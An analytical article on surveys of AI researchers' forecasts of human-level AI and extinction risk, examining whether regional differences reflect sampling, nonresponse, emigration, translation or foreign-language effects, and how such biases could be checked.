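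AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* makes the Greek researchers look more unusual than they were. It reproduces figures from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which give the most-cited authors' dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the same as the dates for all four groups combined, so someone probably copied the wrong row. With these figures, the Greek researchers' date for a 50% chance of human-level AI is ten years later than the most-cited authors' date. In the 2016 chapter, which also gives each group's means and standard deviations, the two dates are the same.

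### Earlier and later national samples

National samples of this kind are rare. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), last updated in January 2024, lists 20 surveys and identifies only the Greek one by country.

In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom recount that some of them answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of these called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie's report, as they quote it, doesn't separate the British answers from the American ones.

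A more recent sample is mostly German. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, analyzed answers from 119 academics working on AI, 77 of them from Germany and 10 from the Netherlands. They invited about 450 researchers worldwide, starting with their own contacts, and asked them to pass the invitation on. More than half of the 119 said they had basic knowledge of AI or were well informed, rather than calling themselves experts.

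Respondents judged short statements about what AI would do within ten years, using a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". Brauner and colleagues converted the scale to run from −100% to +100%. The statement that AI "destroys humanity" averaged −76%, between the lowest and second-lowest points. The statement that humans can no longer control AI averaged −24%, just below the third point.

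These percentages are not probabilities. A respondent who put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10% and one who put it at one in a million could both reasonably choose either of the two lowest points. The ten-year limit also excludes most of the period that the AI Impacts extinction question covers.

The risk ratings are even harder to use. Respondents rated how risky each development would be for them personally, and "destroys humanity" averaged only 31%, well below AI deciding on hiring and firing, at 56%. They can't have thought that losing a job would be worse than human extinction, so presumably many rated extinction low because they considered it unlikely.

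Each person saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 people rated each one, perhaps 16 of them from Germany. The published averages combine all countries. Brauner and colleagues have released their data, but a separate German average would rest on very few answers, and an average for any other country would rest on even fewer.

### International surveys and expert panels

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London had far more respondents and asked which country they worked in. About 11%, or roughly 410 people, named the United Kingdom, and 29% of respondents lived in the European Union. The researchers found no substantial difference between UK-based respondents and the rest on any major issue, but they published no figures from this comparison.

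The survey could have missed a modest difference in concern about catastrophe. At the overall rate of about 3%, about 14 people in the UK would have named existential risk as their greatest worry, and chance alone could have made that number anything from about 7 to 21.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, and 51% agreed while 24% disagreed. The question gave no date or definition, and they don't report the answers by country. The main findings listed for their team's earlier report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), don't compare countries either.

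The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast date was 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

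The next round dealt with catastrophe, which the organizers defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. The 10% estimate equals the Asian median from 2023, but it assumes rapid progress and concerns a different outcome, and many of the panelists are not AI researchers.

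The institute's posts on these two rounds compare the experts with skilled forecasters and the general public but don't compare experts from different countries. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers the first three rounds, compares the experts by occupation and reports small differences, few of them statistically significant. This gives some support to the view that Müller and Bostrom's groups differed more because of recruitment at specialist conferences than because of occupation. However, those three rounds were about AI's progress and effects, not extinction.

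The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). That averages about seven per country, too few for most national comparisons. The study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, mentions participants from Tsinghua University and South Korea's AI Safety Institute but gives only combined results. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continue. The panel also included corporate risk managers and government policymakers, so even a regional breakdown wouldn't isolate the views of AI researchers.

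None of these publications gives separate results for AI researchers in Japan, South Korea, India, Africa or Latin America on catastrophe or timelines. For India, the University College London survey may have enough respondents for a rough estimate. Of its 714 respondents in low- and middle-income countries, 60% worked in China or India, and subtracting the Chinese group leaves roughly 130 in India. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on the AGI question would be about nine percentage points. The other 45 low- and middle-income countries had about 290 respondents in total, an average of six each.

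## How sampling can create or hide a regional difference

Asian graduates expected human-level AI sooner than North American graduates did in all four surveys from 2016 to 2023, but their higher extinction estimate comes from a single survey. Chance, or a modest bias in who replied, could have produced the extinction result. Neither is likely to explain the timeline gap, although part of that gap may be a difference between researchers who emigrated and those who stayed in their home countries.

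### Who could receive an invitation

The organizers took their invitation lists from conferences and a journal that all publish in English. This excluded researchers who publish only in Chinese, as well as those who build AI systems for companies and don't publish at all. North American companies also employ researchers who don't publish, but language is an extra barrier in much of Asia. The Asian graduates on the lists may therefore be less typical of their region's researchers than the North Americans are of theirs. Nobody can check this with the survey data, which cover only people on the lists.

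For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues identified roughly 21,800 authors but had working email addresses for only about 85% of them. They don't report whether the rest came disproportionately from one region.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the 2023 list left out conferences on AI and ethics. Including them might change the overall results, but it would change the comparison between regions only if ethics researchers make up a larger share of the field, or differ more from their colleagues, in some regions than in others.

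### Asian graduates who had left Asia

Most of the Asian graduates in the 2019 survey no longer worked in Asia, and many had left early in their careers. Zhang and colleagues found that 39% of respondents had a first degree from Asia, but only 9% had done a doctorate there. Most North American graduates presumably stayed in North America, where more than half of the respondents worked. The regional comparison is therefore largely between emigrants and people who never emigrated.

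If people who move across the world to work on AI are unusually confident about its progress, whichever country they come from, then emigration would explain some of the "Asian" timeline gap. A 2016 result fits this idea: graduates from the Middle East and the other small regions, many of whom had presumably moved too, gave dates about as early as the Asian graduates did. But in 2019 the 11 graduates from outside Asia, Europe and North America gave slightly later dates than the North Americans. Both results are very weak evidence because they come from so few people.

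Grouping the 2019 respondents by residence would have been difficult. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the same 524 people's answers about migration and counted 209 living in the United States and 21 in China, with the country unknown for 72. A percentage based on 21 people can have a margin of error of about 21 points.

Researchers also move between regions. Among respondents with a first degree from China, 53% put their chance of moving to China within three years above 25%. A researcher who counts as North American in one survey could therefore count as Asian in the next without having changed their estimates. Place of first degree is better for comparisons over time because it stays fixed.

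But where researchers took their first degree is an imperfect guide to their nationality, and the errors usually make a difference look smaller. Suppose that 50% of Asian nationals and 40% of North American nationals would answer the extinction question with 10% or more, but a fifth of each degree group belongs to the other nationality. The degree groups would then show 48% and 42%, reducing the ten-point difference to six points.

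"Asia" is a much more mixed category than "North America". In both 2016 and 2019, more than four fifths of the North American graduates who forecast human-level AI had studied in the United States. Among the Asian graduates who did so, the share who had studied in China fell from 53% to 44%. If Chinese graduates differ from other Asian graduates, a change like this can move the regional average even when no one's views have changed. Grace and colleagues haven't published a breakdown by country for 2023, so Asia's 10% median estimate for extinction could reflect similar views across the region or a high figure in one large country.

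### Who answered

Asian graduates have been somewhat less likely to reply than other researchers. The last column of the table compares their response rate with the rate for everyone the organizers contacted. The 84% figure was published, and the others are calculated from the shares in the table and each survey's overall response rate.

| Survey | Asian share of respondents | Asian share of non-respondents | Asian response rate as a share of the overall rate |
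|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30.5% | 34.3% | 91% |
| 2019, new sample | 39% | 43% | 92% |
| 2019, people recontacted from 2016 | 14% | 29% | 55% |
| 2023 | Not published | Not published | 84% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues report a p-value of 0.28 for the 2016 difference, and they couldn't find the region of 8% of respondents and 13% of non-respondents. The 2023 figure is based on samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. If Asian graduates make up about two fifths of the field, the true figure could be from roughly 73% to 97%.

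A low response rate in one region doesn't by itself distort a comparison between regions. If the Asian graduates who reply are typical of those who don't, their smaller number makes their median less precise, but no more likely to be too high than too low.

The lower response rate among Asian graduates does distort the result for all regions together. AI Impacts argues that a survey without this bias would find AI "to be sooner and more risky". That is probably right, but the effect is small. Asian graduates made up 39% of the regional sample in 2023, and correcting for a response rate of 84% would raise this to about 46%. Asian graduates expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in roughly 17 years, and everyone else in roughly 28, so the correction would shorten the overall estimate by less than a year.

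#### The recontacted group

The loss of Asian graduates was much greater when the 2019 team wrote again to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. If the shares in the table apply to all 352, about 13% of the Asian graduates replied, compared with about 32% of the North American graduates.

When Zhang and colleagues put all the traits into one regression, they found no statistically significant link between any single trait and replying. But the regression includes both region and country, which overlap, so it spreads a single geographic difference across several variables. Added together, its coefficients imply that an American graduate was still about 18 percentage points more likely to reply than a Chinese graduate whose other traits were similar.

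The team could match the forecasts of 49 people. In 2016, these people had given a date four years later than the full sample's, as one would expect from a group that had lost many of its Asian members. Their next forecast was later still, which attrition can't explain because the same people made both forecasts. But perhaps only seven of them were Asian graduates, too few to show whether Asian graduates changed their minds or whether the regional gap narrowed.

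#### Payment

In 2023 the organizers first offered $50 to a random group of 1,003 authors and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone.

AI Impacts explains that participants' options of a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity varied by country. In some countries only the donation was available, and the payment service barred some people from receiving anything. Grace and colleagues don't name the countries.

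Paying respondents tends to attract people who have no particular interest in the subject. In countries where personal payments weren't available, more of the respondents may have already thought a lot about AI's effects, and such people gave higher extinction estimates in 2023. If those countries were mainly in Asia, this could have raised the Asian median. But the payment limits applied only to people living in those countries, so if most Asian graduates lived elsewhere, as in 2019, the effect on the whole group was probably small.

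### How chance could double a median

Suppose a survey asks 500 Asian and 350 North American graduates for the probability that AI causes human extinction. These group sizes are invented but close to the likely numbers who answered the open-ended extinction question in 2023. In the Asian group, 48% answer 5% or less, compared with 52% in the North American group. Nobody answers between 5% and 10%.

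Suppose 52% of North American respondents and 48% of Asian respondents answer 5%, and everyone else answers 10%. The North American median is then 5%, because more than half of that group gave the lower answer, and the Asian median is 10%, because less than half did. One median is twice the other, although the shares giving the lower answer differ by only four percentage points.

The standard error of that four-point difference is the square root of (0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 500) + (0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 350), or about 3.5 points. The approximate 95% range for the true difference runs from 11 points in the observed direction to 3 points in the opposite direction, so it includes zero. If the two populations had identical views, samples of these sizes would differ by at least four points about a quarter of the time.

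The real survey wasn't split quite so evenly, since 47% of all respondents to the open-ended version answered 10% or more. If that share were the same in every region, an Asian sample of about 510 people would still have a median of 10% in roughly one survey in eleven. A median that high in Europe or North America would also have attracted attention, and there is about a 30% chance that at least one of the three regions would have one.

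If Grace and colleagues combined all three versions of the question instead of using only the open-ended one, the groups were about twice as large. The chance of a 10% median then falls to about 1% for Asia alone and 7% for at least one of the three regions. Chance is therefore a fairly unlikely explanation in that case, but a plausible one if they used only the open-ended version.

### When worried people reply more often

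A larger sample reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't help if people's opinions affect whether they reply. Suppose a region has 10,000 AI researchers. If they all answered the extinction question, the median would be 5%, and 40% of them would answer 10% or more. But only 19% of that more worried group reply, along with 12% of the rest.

| | Researchers | Response rate | Respondents | Share of respondents |
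|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would answer 10% or more | 4,000 | 19% | 760 | 51% |
| Would answer 5% or less | 6,000 | 12% | 720 | 49% |
| Total | 10,000 | 14.8% | 1,480 | 100% |

The survey would report a median of 10%. Its overall response rate would be 14.8%, almost the same as the real rate in 2023, so readers could not use it to detect a problem.

A survey could show a false regional difference if worried researchers were more likely to reply in one region than in another. Even if they were equally eager to reply everywhere, the survey could exaggerate a small difference. Suppose 40% of researchers in one region and 38% in another would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If these researchers replied at a higher rate than their colleagues, and the rates were the same in both regions, they could make up just over half of respondents in the first region and 49% in the second. The reported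 median could then be 10% in the first region and 5% in the second.

The bias in this example is smaller than some found in the real 2023 survey. The less worried researchers are 78% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, while the survey's figures were 61% for people working in industry and 66% for women. Those traits could affect participation whatever the survey is about. For opinions about extinction to matter as much, people would need some idea of the subject before deciding whether to take part, and the invitation described it only as the future of AI progress.

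### What comparing respondents with non-respondents can rule out

The survey teams used public information to compare people who hadn't replied with those who had. In 2016, respondents averaged fewer citations (2,741 versus 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 versus 11.1) than nonrespondents, and a smaller share were women (5% versus 10%). None of these traits had a detectable effect on timelines in that year's regression. Grace and colleagues concluded that they could rule out a large bias from the traits they had measured, but not from other traits.

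Opinion was not one of the traits measured. In the invented region above, the people who replied could match those who didn't on gender, citations, seniority and place of first degree, and the median estimate would still be wrong.

There is some direct evidence that opinions affect who takes part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer, telling Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Mitchell also declined, but only out of a habit of ignoring requests from strangers, which has no obvious connection with views on extinction.

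In 2024, AI Impacts gave people a link where they could explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 explanations were available, and two mentioned the expected consequences of such research. The reasons included a wish to slow AI down and a worry that long-term risks distract from present problems. Refusals for these two reasons would probably bias the estimates in opposite directions, since someone who wants to slow AI down is likely to be more worried than average.

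Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 (15%) left without answering anything, and 95% of the rest reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the overall median would still be 5%.

That calculation supports the overall median more strongly than it supports the median for Asian graduates. It amounts to checking the answer 45% of the way up the ranking instead of the middle one. If fewer than 55% of Asian graduates answered 10% or more, which is quite possible, that answer would be 5%. AI Impacts also notes that respondents who had thought little about the subject had the same 5% median as the whole sample, so enthusiasts can't explain the overall result. It hasn't published the same check for Asian graduates alone.

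Researchers' opinions could also have affected who responded, hiding part of a real difference. AI Impacts supposes that people who studied in the United States are more likely to recognize its name than those who studied in Asia or Europe. If recognizing the name made worried researchers more likely to respond, or skeptical ones less likely, it would have raised the North American estimates most and made the published gap narrower than the true one.

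### Which faults could explain which result

| Possible fault | Earlier Asian timelines in four surveys | Higher Asian extinction median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Answers clustering on 5% and 10% | No | Could turn a small difference into a doubling |
| Fewer replies from Asian graduates | No | No |
| Limits on payment in 2023 | No | Possible, but probably a small effect |
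| Opinions affecting who replies | Only if the effect was strong and recurred | Possible with a modest effect |
| Comparing emigrants with people who stayed | Possible | Possible |

Chance is unlikely to explain the timeline gap, because the 2016 difference between Asian and North American graduates was five times its standard error and later surveys found a gap in the same direction. The clustering of answers on 5% and 10% doesn't affect the timeline results, because they come from averaging or comparing fitted curves.

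Researchers' opinions would have to affect whether they replied very strongly to produce the timeline gap. Judging by how much individual forecasts varied in 2016, that year's gap would require something like the half of Asian graduates with the longest timelines all not replying, while North Americans replied regardless of their views. The smaller gap in 2023 would require the quarter with the longest timelines not to reply. This bias would also have to recur across surveys with different invitations, payments and lists of conferences.

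Emigration is harder to dismiss as an explanation because every survey assigned people to regions by where they earned their first degree. If emigrants expect faster progress, the gap would appear in every survey, and larger samples would only make the estimate of its size more precise. The difference between the groups would be real, but attributing it to Asia would be a mistake. The same could be true of extinction estimates, although nobody has shown that emigrants are more worried.

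### Checks that would help

The simplest improvement would be to publish a range for each regional median. To find this range, an analyst can draw a region's respondents at random, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the median varies. In the invented example about chance, the Asian median would keep switching between 5% and 10%.

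The full distribution of answers would also show whether a region has an unusually large group of very worried researchers, such as those who answered 50% or more. Neither the median nor the share answering 10% or more can show that.

Reweighting can correct for known differences in response. If industry researchers from Asia replied half as often as academics from Asia, each industry answer could count twice. This requires data on non-respondents within each region. The 2023 sample of 589 might include about 250 Asian graduates. Industry and academic researchers in that survey both gave a median extinction estimate of 5%, so adjusting for workplace would probably change little. Reweighting also can't correct for differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents, because nobody knows what the non-respondents would have said.

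Persuading more people to reply would better test whether opinion affected who responded. AI Impacts suggests paying some participants much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. The team could choose these participants at random within each region. If higher pay raised the response rate among Asian graduates and lowered their median to 5%, the original 10% was probably due to who had replied. A cheaper but weaker test would compare people who answered the first invitation with those who answered only after several reminders, assuming that late respondents resemble non-respondents.

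Analysts need to know both where researchers earned their first degree and where they live now to separate the effect of emigration from that of region of origin. They could compare Asian graduates working in North America with Asian graduates who stayed in Asia, and with European graduates who moved to North America. If both emigrant groups gave similar forecasts, and expected HLMI sooner than people who had stayed in their home regions, emigration would be the better explanation.

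The 2023 survey may have been large enough to detect some regional differences. If 12% of its respondents worked in Asia, as in 2019, that would be about 330 people. Around 200 of them would have forecast HLMI, enough to detect a timeline gap as large as the one in 2016. Only about 160 would have answered the open-ended extinction question, so the share answering 10% or more would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A difference of a few points in that share might be enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, but it would be too small to detect.

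## Language, translation and the use of probability scales

Even a perfect sample could give misleading regional medians if researchers in different regions understood the questions or used percentages differently. Many people answered the conference surveys in a second language, while respondents to the surveys inside China read Chinese questions, some translated from English. Answering in English probably didn't raise Asian graduates' extinction estimates, since experiments suggest that using a second language tends to make risks seem smaller, if it has any effect. However, different readings of a single phrase could have raised those estimates.

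### English questions for readers with other first languages

The AI Impacts surveys seem to have been conducted only in English. The 2022 form opens in English without offering another language, and Grace and colleagues mention no translation of the nearly identical 2023 questions. Asian and European graduates made up about 70% of the 2023 regional comparison of HLMI forecasts. Some of them grew up speaking English or took their degrees in it, but English was probably a second language for more than half of the whole sample.

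These respondents read and write technical English at work, but "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" isn't technical English, and a reader has to notice that "similarly" limits the phrase to outcomes about as bad as extinction. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, a further 3% chance of permanently taking control of humanity's future, and a further 10% chance of taking over much of the economy and government in a way that people could later reverse. The researcher would answer 5% if they read the phrase as intended, but 15% if they thought it included reversible losses of control.

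| Reading of the extinction question | Outcomes counted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | Death of everyone | 2% |
| As intended | Extinction or a permanent loss of control | 5% |
| Loose | Any large loss of human influence | 15% |

A few loose readings would be enough to change a region's median. In a group with a median of 5% under the intended reading, 46% might answer 10% or more. If one in ten of the others read the phrase loosely and answered 10% or more as a result, that share would rise to 51% and the median to 10%. Nobody has tested whether Asian graduates read the phrase loosely more often than others.

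The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" affects timelines. A researcher who expects machines to be capable of every task in 25 years, and companies to take another 20 years to put them to work, should answer 25 but would answer 45 if they missed the instruction. The mistake is easy to make because the question that follows is about the probability of HLMI "existing". The questions about narrower tasks define "feasible" as something a leading lab could do within a year if it chose to, but the HLMI question doesn't include a definition. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people had adoption in mind when they forecast full automation of labor, despite being given the same instruction.

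This mistake makes timelines longer. If people reading in a second language made it more often, Asian graduates would have given later dates than North Americans, but they gave earlier ones.

Some respondents clearly misunderstood questions in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues found 196 people, about 7% of the sample, who gave a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one. Seven of them also gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if the dates were competing outcomes. Others typed a calendar year where the form asked for a number of years. When asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much of some input, such as funding, far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%. The team took this as another possible sign of confusion.

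Native speakers make such mistakes too, and the published results don't break the mistakes down by region. An analyst with the raw answers could check whether Asian graduates made them more often. The 2022 form also invited comments on how people interpreted the questions, and those comments might show what they took "disempowerment" to mean.

### Experiments on judging risk in a second language

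To study whether people judge things differently in a foreign language, psychologists usually take native speakers of one language and randomly assign them to read the same material in that language or a foreign one. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review of this research, points out that random assignment separates the effect of language from that of culture. The AI surveys can't separate the two because everyone read the same English text.

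In *The Effect of Foreign Language in Judgments of Risk and Benefit*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Savadori (2015) asked Italian speakers to rate 26 hazards, including nanotechnology and pesticides. In the master's thesis *How Foreign Language Influences Subjective Judgments of Future Events*, Zheng (2022) asked Chinese students how likely they were to experience 12 good or bad events, such as getting the job they wanted or dying alone. In *Low foreign language proficiency reduces optimism about the personal future*, Oganian, Heekeren and Korn (2018) asked German speakers for the percentage chance that they would experience each of 70 bad events, such as cancer.

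| Experiment | Participants | Average judgment | Native language | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadjichristidis and colleagues, first experiment | 92 | Risk, from 1 to 7 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Hadjichristidis and colleagues, second experiment | 120 | Risk, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.96 |
| Zheng | 281 | Likelihood, on a seven-point scale | 4.24 | 4.10 |
| Oganian and colleagues, laboratory experiment | 45 | Probability of bad events | 36.6% | 35.5% |

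The Italian speakers rated hazards as slightly less risky and slightly more beneficial in English, by about a quarter of a point or less. When the researchers compared the two groups of people, the risk difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment and the benefit difference only in the first. Participants who read in English also reported more positive feelings about the hazards, which seemed to account for the differences in judgment.

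Zheng's results are especially relevant because the participants were native Chinese speakers and the subject was the future. Those who read in English thought bad events were less likely than those who read in Chinese did, by about a third of a standard deviation, but thought good events were equally likely. But the effects for good and bad events weren't significantly different, so the experiment doesn't establish that English affects only judgments of bad events. *On not testing the foreign-language effect* (2015) makes a similar criticism of five influential early experiments on decision-making. It reanalyzes the original data and finds that the conclusions of four were invalid because the experimenters hadn't tested whether an effect in one language differed from the effect in the other.

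The experiment by Oganian and colleagues is the closest in form to the extinction question because participants answered in percentages. Like AI researchers, they were highly proficient in English. The experiment found no significant difference between the languages, but with only 45 participants, it could have missed one. The approximate 95% range for the effect of English is from 5 percentage points lower to 3 points higher.

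In three larger online experiments, Oganian and colleagues found that people with a poor command of the foreign language were less optimistic about their own future compared with an average person's. This finding probably has little bearing on estimates of extinction, which would happen to everyone at once, or on researchers who publish in English.

Two meta-analyses, *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) and *Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio and colleagues, 2022), found that using a foreign language affects choices in gambles and moral dilemmas, but they didn't cover estimates of probability. Neither detected a difference by language proficiency, although Circi and colleagues tested this only for moral decisions. Researchers with good English may therefore still be affected. Circi and colleagues also found that the size of the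 effect on moral decisions depended on how similar the two languages were, so it could differ between Chinese and German speakers.

According to the 2026 review, the effect is strongest for emotional subjects described at length and often absent when people work mainly with numbers. The extinction question has an emotional subject but is one sentence long and asks for a number, so it is hard to predict whether the effect would appear.

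Disagreement about the cause makes prediction harder still. A common explanation is that a foreign language arouses less emotion, but *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, another review, reports that reduced emotion mostly did not predict the changes in people's decisions. Zheng found no reduction in the emotions people expected to feel, and suggested instead that a foreign language makes events seem more distant and therefore less likely. This idea comes from construal level theory, which links psychological distance to abstract thinking. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies of the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate, which weakens Zheng's explanation but not the finding it was meant to explain.

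#### What this implies for the regional gaps

Where these experiments found a difference in judged risk, people judged the risk lower in English. If the same applies to extinction, the English questionnaire lowered Asian graduates' estimates, and the gap with North Americans would have been wider had everyone answered in their first language.

European graduates' answers make the second-language explanation even less likely. Most of them also answered in a second language, but their median was 5%, the same as North Americans'. If reading in a second language raised everyone's estimates, it should have raised theirs too.

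The Italian finding on benefits looks more promising, because Asian graduates gave higher probabilities to good long-run outcomes than North Americans did. But graduates from the other regions, most of them European, had the same medians for good outcomes as North Americans.

The experiments also don't help explain the timeline gap. If reading in English makes future events seem less likely in general, it should make respondents expect HLMI later. English also may not be the more distant language for this subject. Someone who learned machine learning from English papers and did a doctorate in California may find it easier to think about AI in English than in Chinese.

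### Chinese words with wider or narrower meanings

Surveys in Chinese avoid the second-language problem, but they are hard to compare with English surveys because several important terms don't match well between the two languages.

| English term | Common Chinese term | More literal meaning | What a respondent might think of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | *anquan* (安全) | Safety or security | Hacking, data leaks or national security |
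| Existential risk | *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险) | Risk to survival | Extinction, but not permanent disempowerment |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) | General or general-purpose AI | Chatbots that already exist |
| Loss of control | *shikong* (失控) | Going out of control | An ordinary malfunction or accident |

The ambiguity of *anquan* matters most for questions about policy. In the 2023 survey on pausing AI, for example, most AI researchers supported a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. If the Chinese question used *anquan*, as seems likely, some of them may have been thinking about the security of personal data. Similarly, a Chinese researcher who says that AI *anquan* deserves more attention may or may not be worried about extinction.

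*Shengcun fengxian* ("risk to survival") may be narrower than "existential risk", which philosophers also use for outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential. It may also be wider, because *shengcun* can refer to making a living, so in some contexts a threat to it could be economic. The share of respondents in the 2021 survey who saw an existential risk in strong AI might have been different if the question had explicitly mentioned human extinction.

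The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* could produce misleading timelines because it can translate both AGI and "general-purpose AI", the European Union's legal term for a category that includes many current models. Someone asked when it will arrive could reasonably answer that it already has. Zeng and Sun avoided this problem by asking about "strong AI" and defining it.

The student survey's switch from "transformative AI" to "frontier AI" also changed which systems the term covered. "Transformative" describes how much a system changes the world, but the most advanced model at any time counts as "frontier" even if it changes nothing.

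"Disempowerment" would also be hard to translate into Chinese. A translator could write that humanity "loses power" or that something "deprives humanity of power". The second suggests an agent that takes power away, while the first also covers people gradually handing decisions to machines. English readers each have to choose between these meanings, but a translator would choose one wording for all Chinese readers. The translation could therefore produce more uniform answers than the original, yet make the Chinese and English answers harder to compare.

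Words for probability are also hard to translate, as *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) highlights in a study in five languages of the words people chose for probabilities shown as grids of symbols. The extinction question largely avoids this problem by asking for a number. But if an American poll offers "somewhat likely" as an answer, the phrase used in a Chinese version may imply a higher or lower probability.

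### How to check a translation

The usual first check is back-translation. One person translates the questions into Chinese, another translates them back into English without seeing the original, and the team compares the two English versions. Zheng's materials went through this process, and three native Chinese speakers with good English checked them for consistency. At the end of the experiment, participants who had read the events in English also translated them into Chinese, which showed whether they had understood the events.

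Back-translation catches mistakes better than it catches ambiguity. If "AI safety" is translated as *rengong zhineng anquan*, a second translator who knows the subject will probably turn it back into "AI safety". The English versions then match, although some Chinese readers will still think of data leaks because *anquan* also means "security".

A test of measurement equivalence uses people's answers instead of the wording. It needs several questions about the same underlying opinion, such as how dangerous a person thinks AI is. In the standard model, the answer to each question is

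answer = *a* + *b* × opinion + error,

where *a* is the answer expected from someone whose opinion is at zero and *b* is how strongly the answer changes with opinion. If *b* is the same in two groups, an analyst can compare how opinions relate to other things in each group. To compare the groups' averages, *a* must be the same too. Otherwise, people with identical opinions would give different answers. If *a* were three points higher on the Chinese version of a question, the Chinese average would be three points higher even if both groups agreed completely.

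With only one extinction question, this test can't distinguish a higher *a* from a more worried group. The 2023 survey also asked for the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, but two questions are still too few to estimate the full model. A survey designed for this test could ask each person four or five differently worded questions about catastrophe.

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people or situations that survey respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Because everyone rates the same descriptions, differences in the ratings show how people use the scale. In a 2004 study, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, but they also rated the people in the vignettes differently. After the researchers adjusted for this,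 the ranking of the two countries reversed.

In AI surveys, vignettes could test what respondents understand by "disempowerment". Respondents might read about one world where AI runs most companies but elected governments can switch it off, and another where people live comfortably but can never regain control, then say whether each counts as an outcome similar to extinction. If Asian graduates counted the first world more often than North Americans did, their higher median estimate for extinction would partly reflect a wider definition.

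None of the surveys of AI researchers or Chinese students seems to have reported any of these three checks. The student survey's organizers tried to word each question so that a person would answer it the same way in either language, but they don't describe a back-translation. AI Impacts again tested new questions in interviews before the 2023 survey, but Grace and colleagues don't say how many of the interviewees spoke English as a second language.

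Zheng's design would also work for the extinction question. A team could randomly assign Chinese researchers who read English well to answer it in Chinese or English, then compare the shares answering 10% or more. An effect as large as the one Zheng found for bad events would change that share by roughly 12 percentage points, and about 270 people per language would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a seven-point effect would take about 800 per language. Testing German researchers in German and English as well would help show whether any difference came from Chinese in particular or from using a first language.

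### Habits in using scales and percentages

People who understand a question in the same way can still use the answer scale differently. These habits, called response styles, include favoring the midpoint or the extremes. In a 1995 study of high-school students, the psychologists Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint of rating scales more often than American and Canadian students, while the Americans chose the extremes most often. The differences were small and had little effect on comparisons of the countries' average answers.

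In a typical experiment on probability judgments, people answer general-knowledge questions with two options and state how sure they are of each answer. Someone who is 90% sure on average but right only 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The American psychologist J. Frank Yates and colleagues found in several studies that Chinese participants were more overconfident than Americans, while Japanese participants generally weren't. A preference for the middle of rating scales therefore doesn't seem to apply to percentages, and "Asian" is too broad a category for predicting how people use them.

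The table shows the effect each habit would have if it were more common among Asian graduates than among others with the same opinions. The last column compares that effect with the 2023 results, in which the Asian median was higher on the extinction question but equal for "extremely bad".

| Habit | Extinction estimate near 5% | Probability of "extremely bad" | Fit with 2023 medians |
|---|---|---|---|
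| Preferring the middle | Rises towards 50% | Rises towards 20%, an equal share | Partial |
| Answering 50% to mean "I don't know" | More answers of 50% | Little change | Good |
| Preferring the extremes | Usually falls towards 0% | Usually falls towards 0% | Poor |
| Giving higher numbers in general | Rises | Little change, because the total is fixed | Good |
| Overconfidence | Falls towards 0% for people who doubt it will happen | Falls towards 0% for the same people | Poor |

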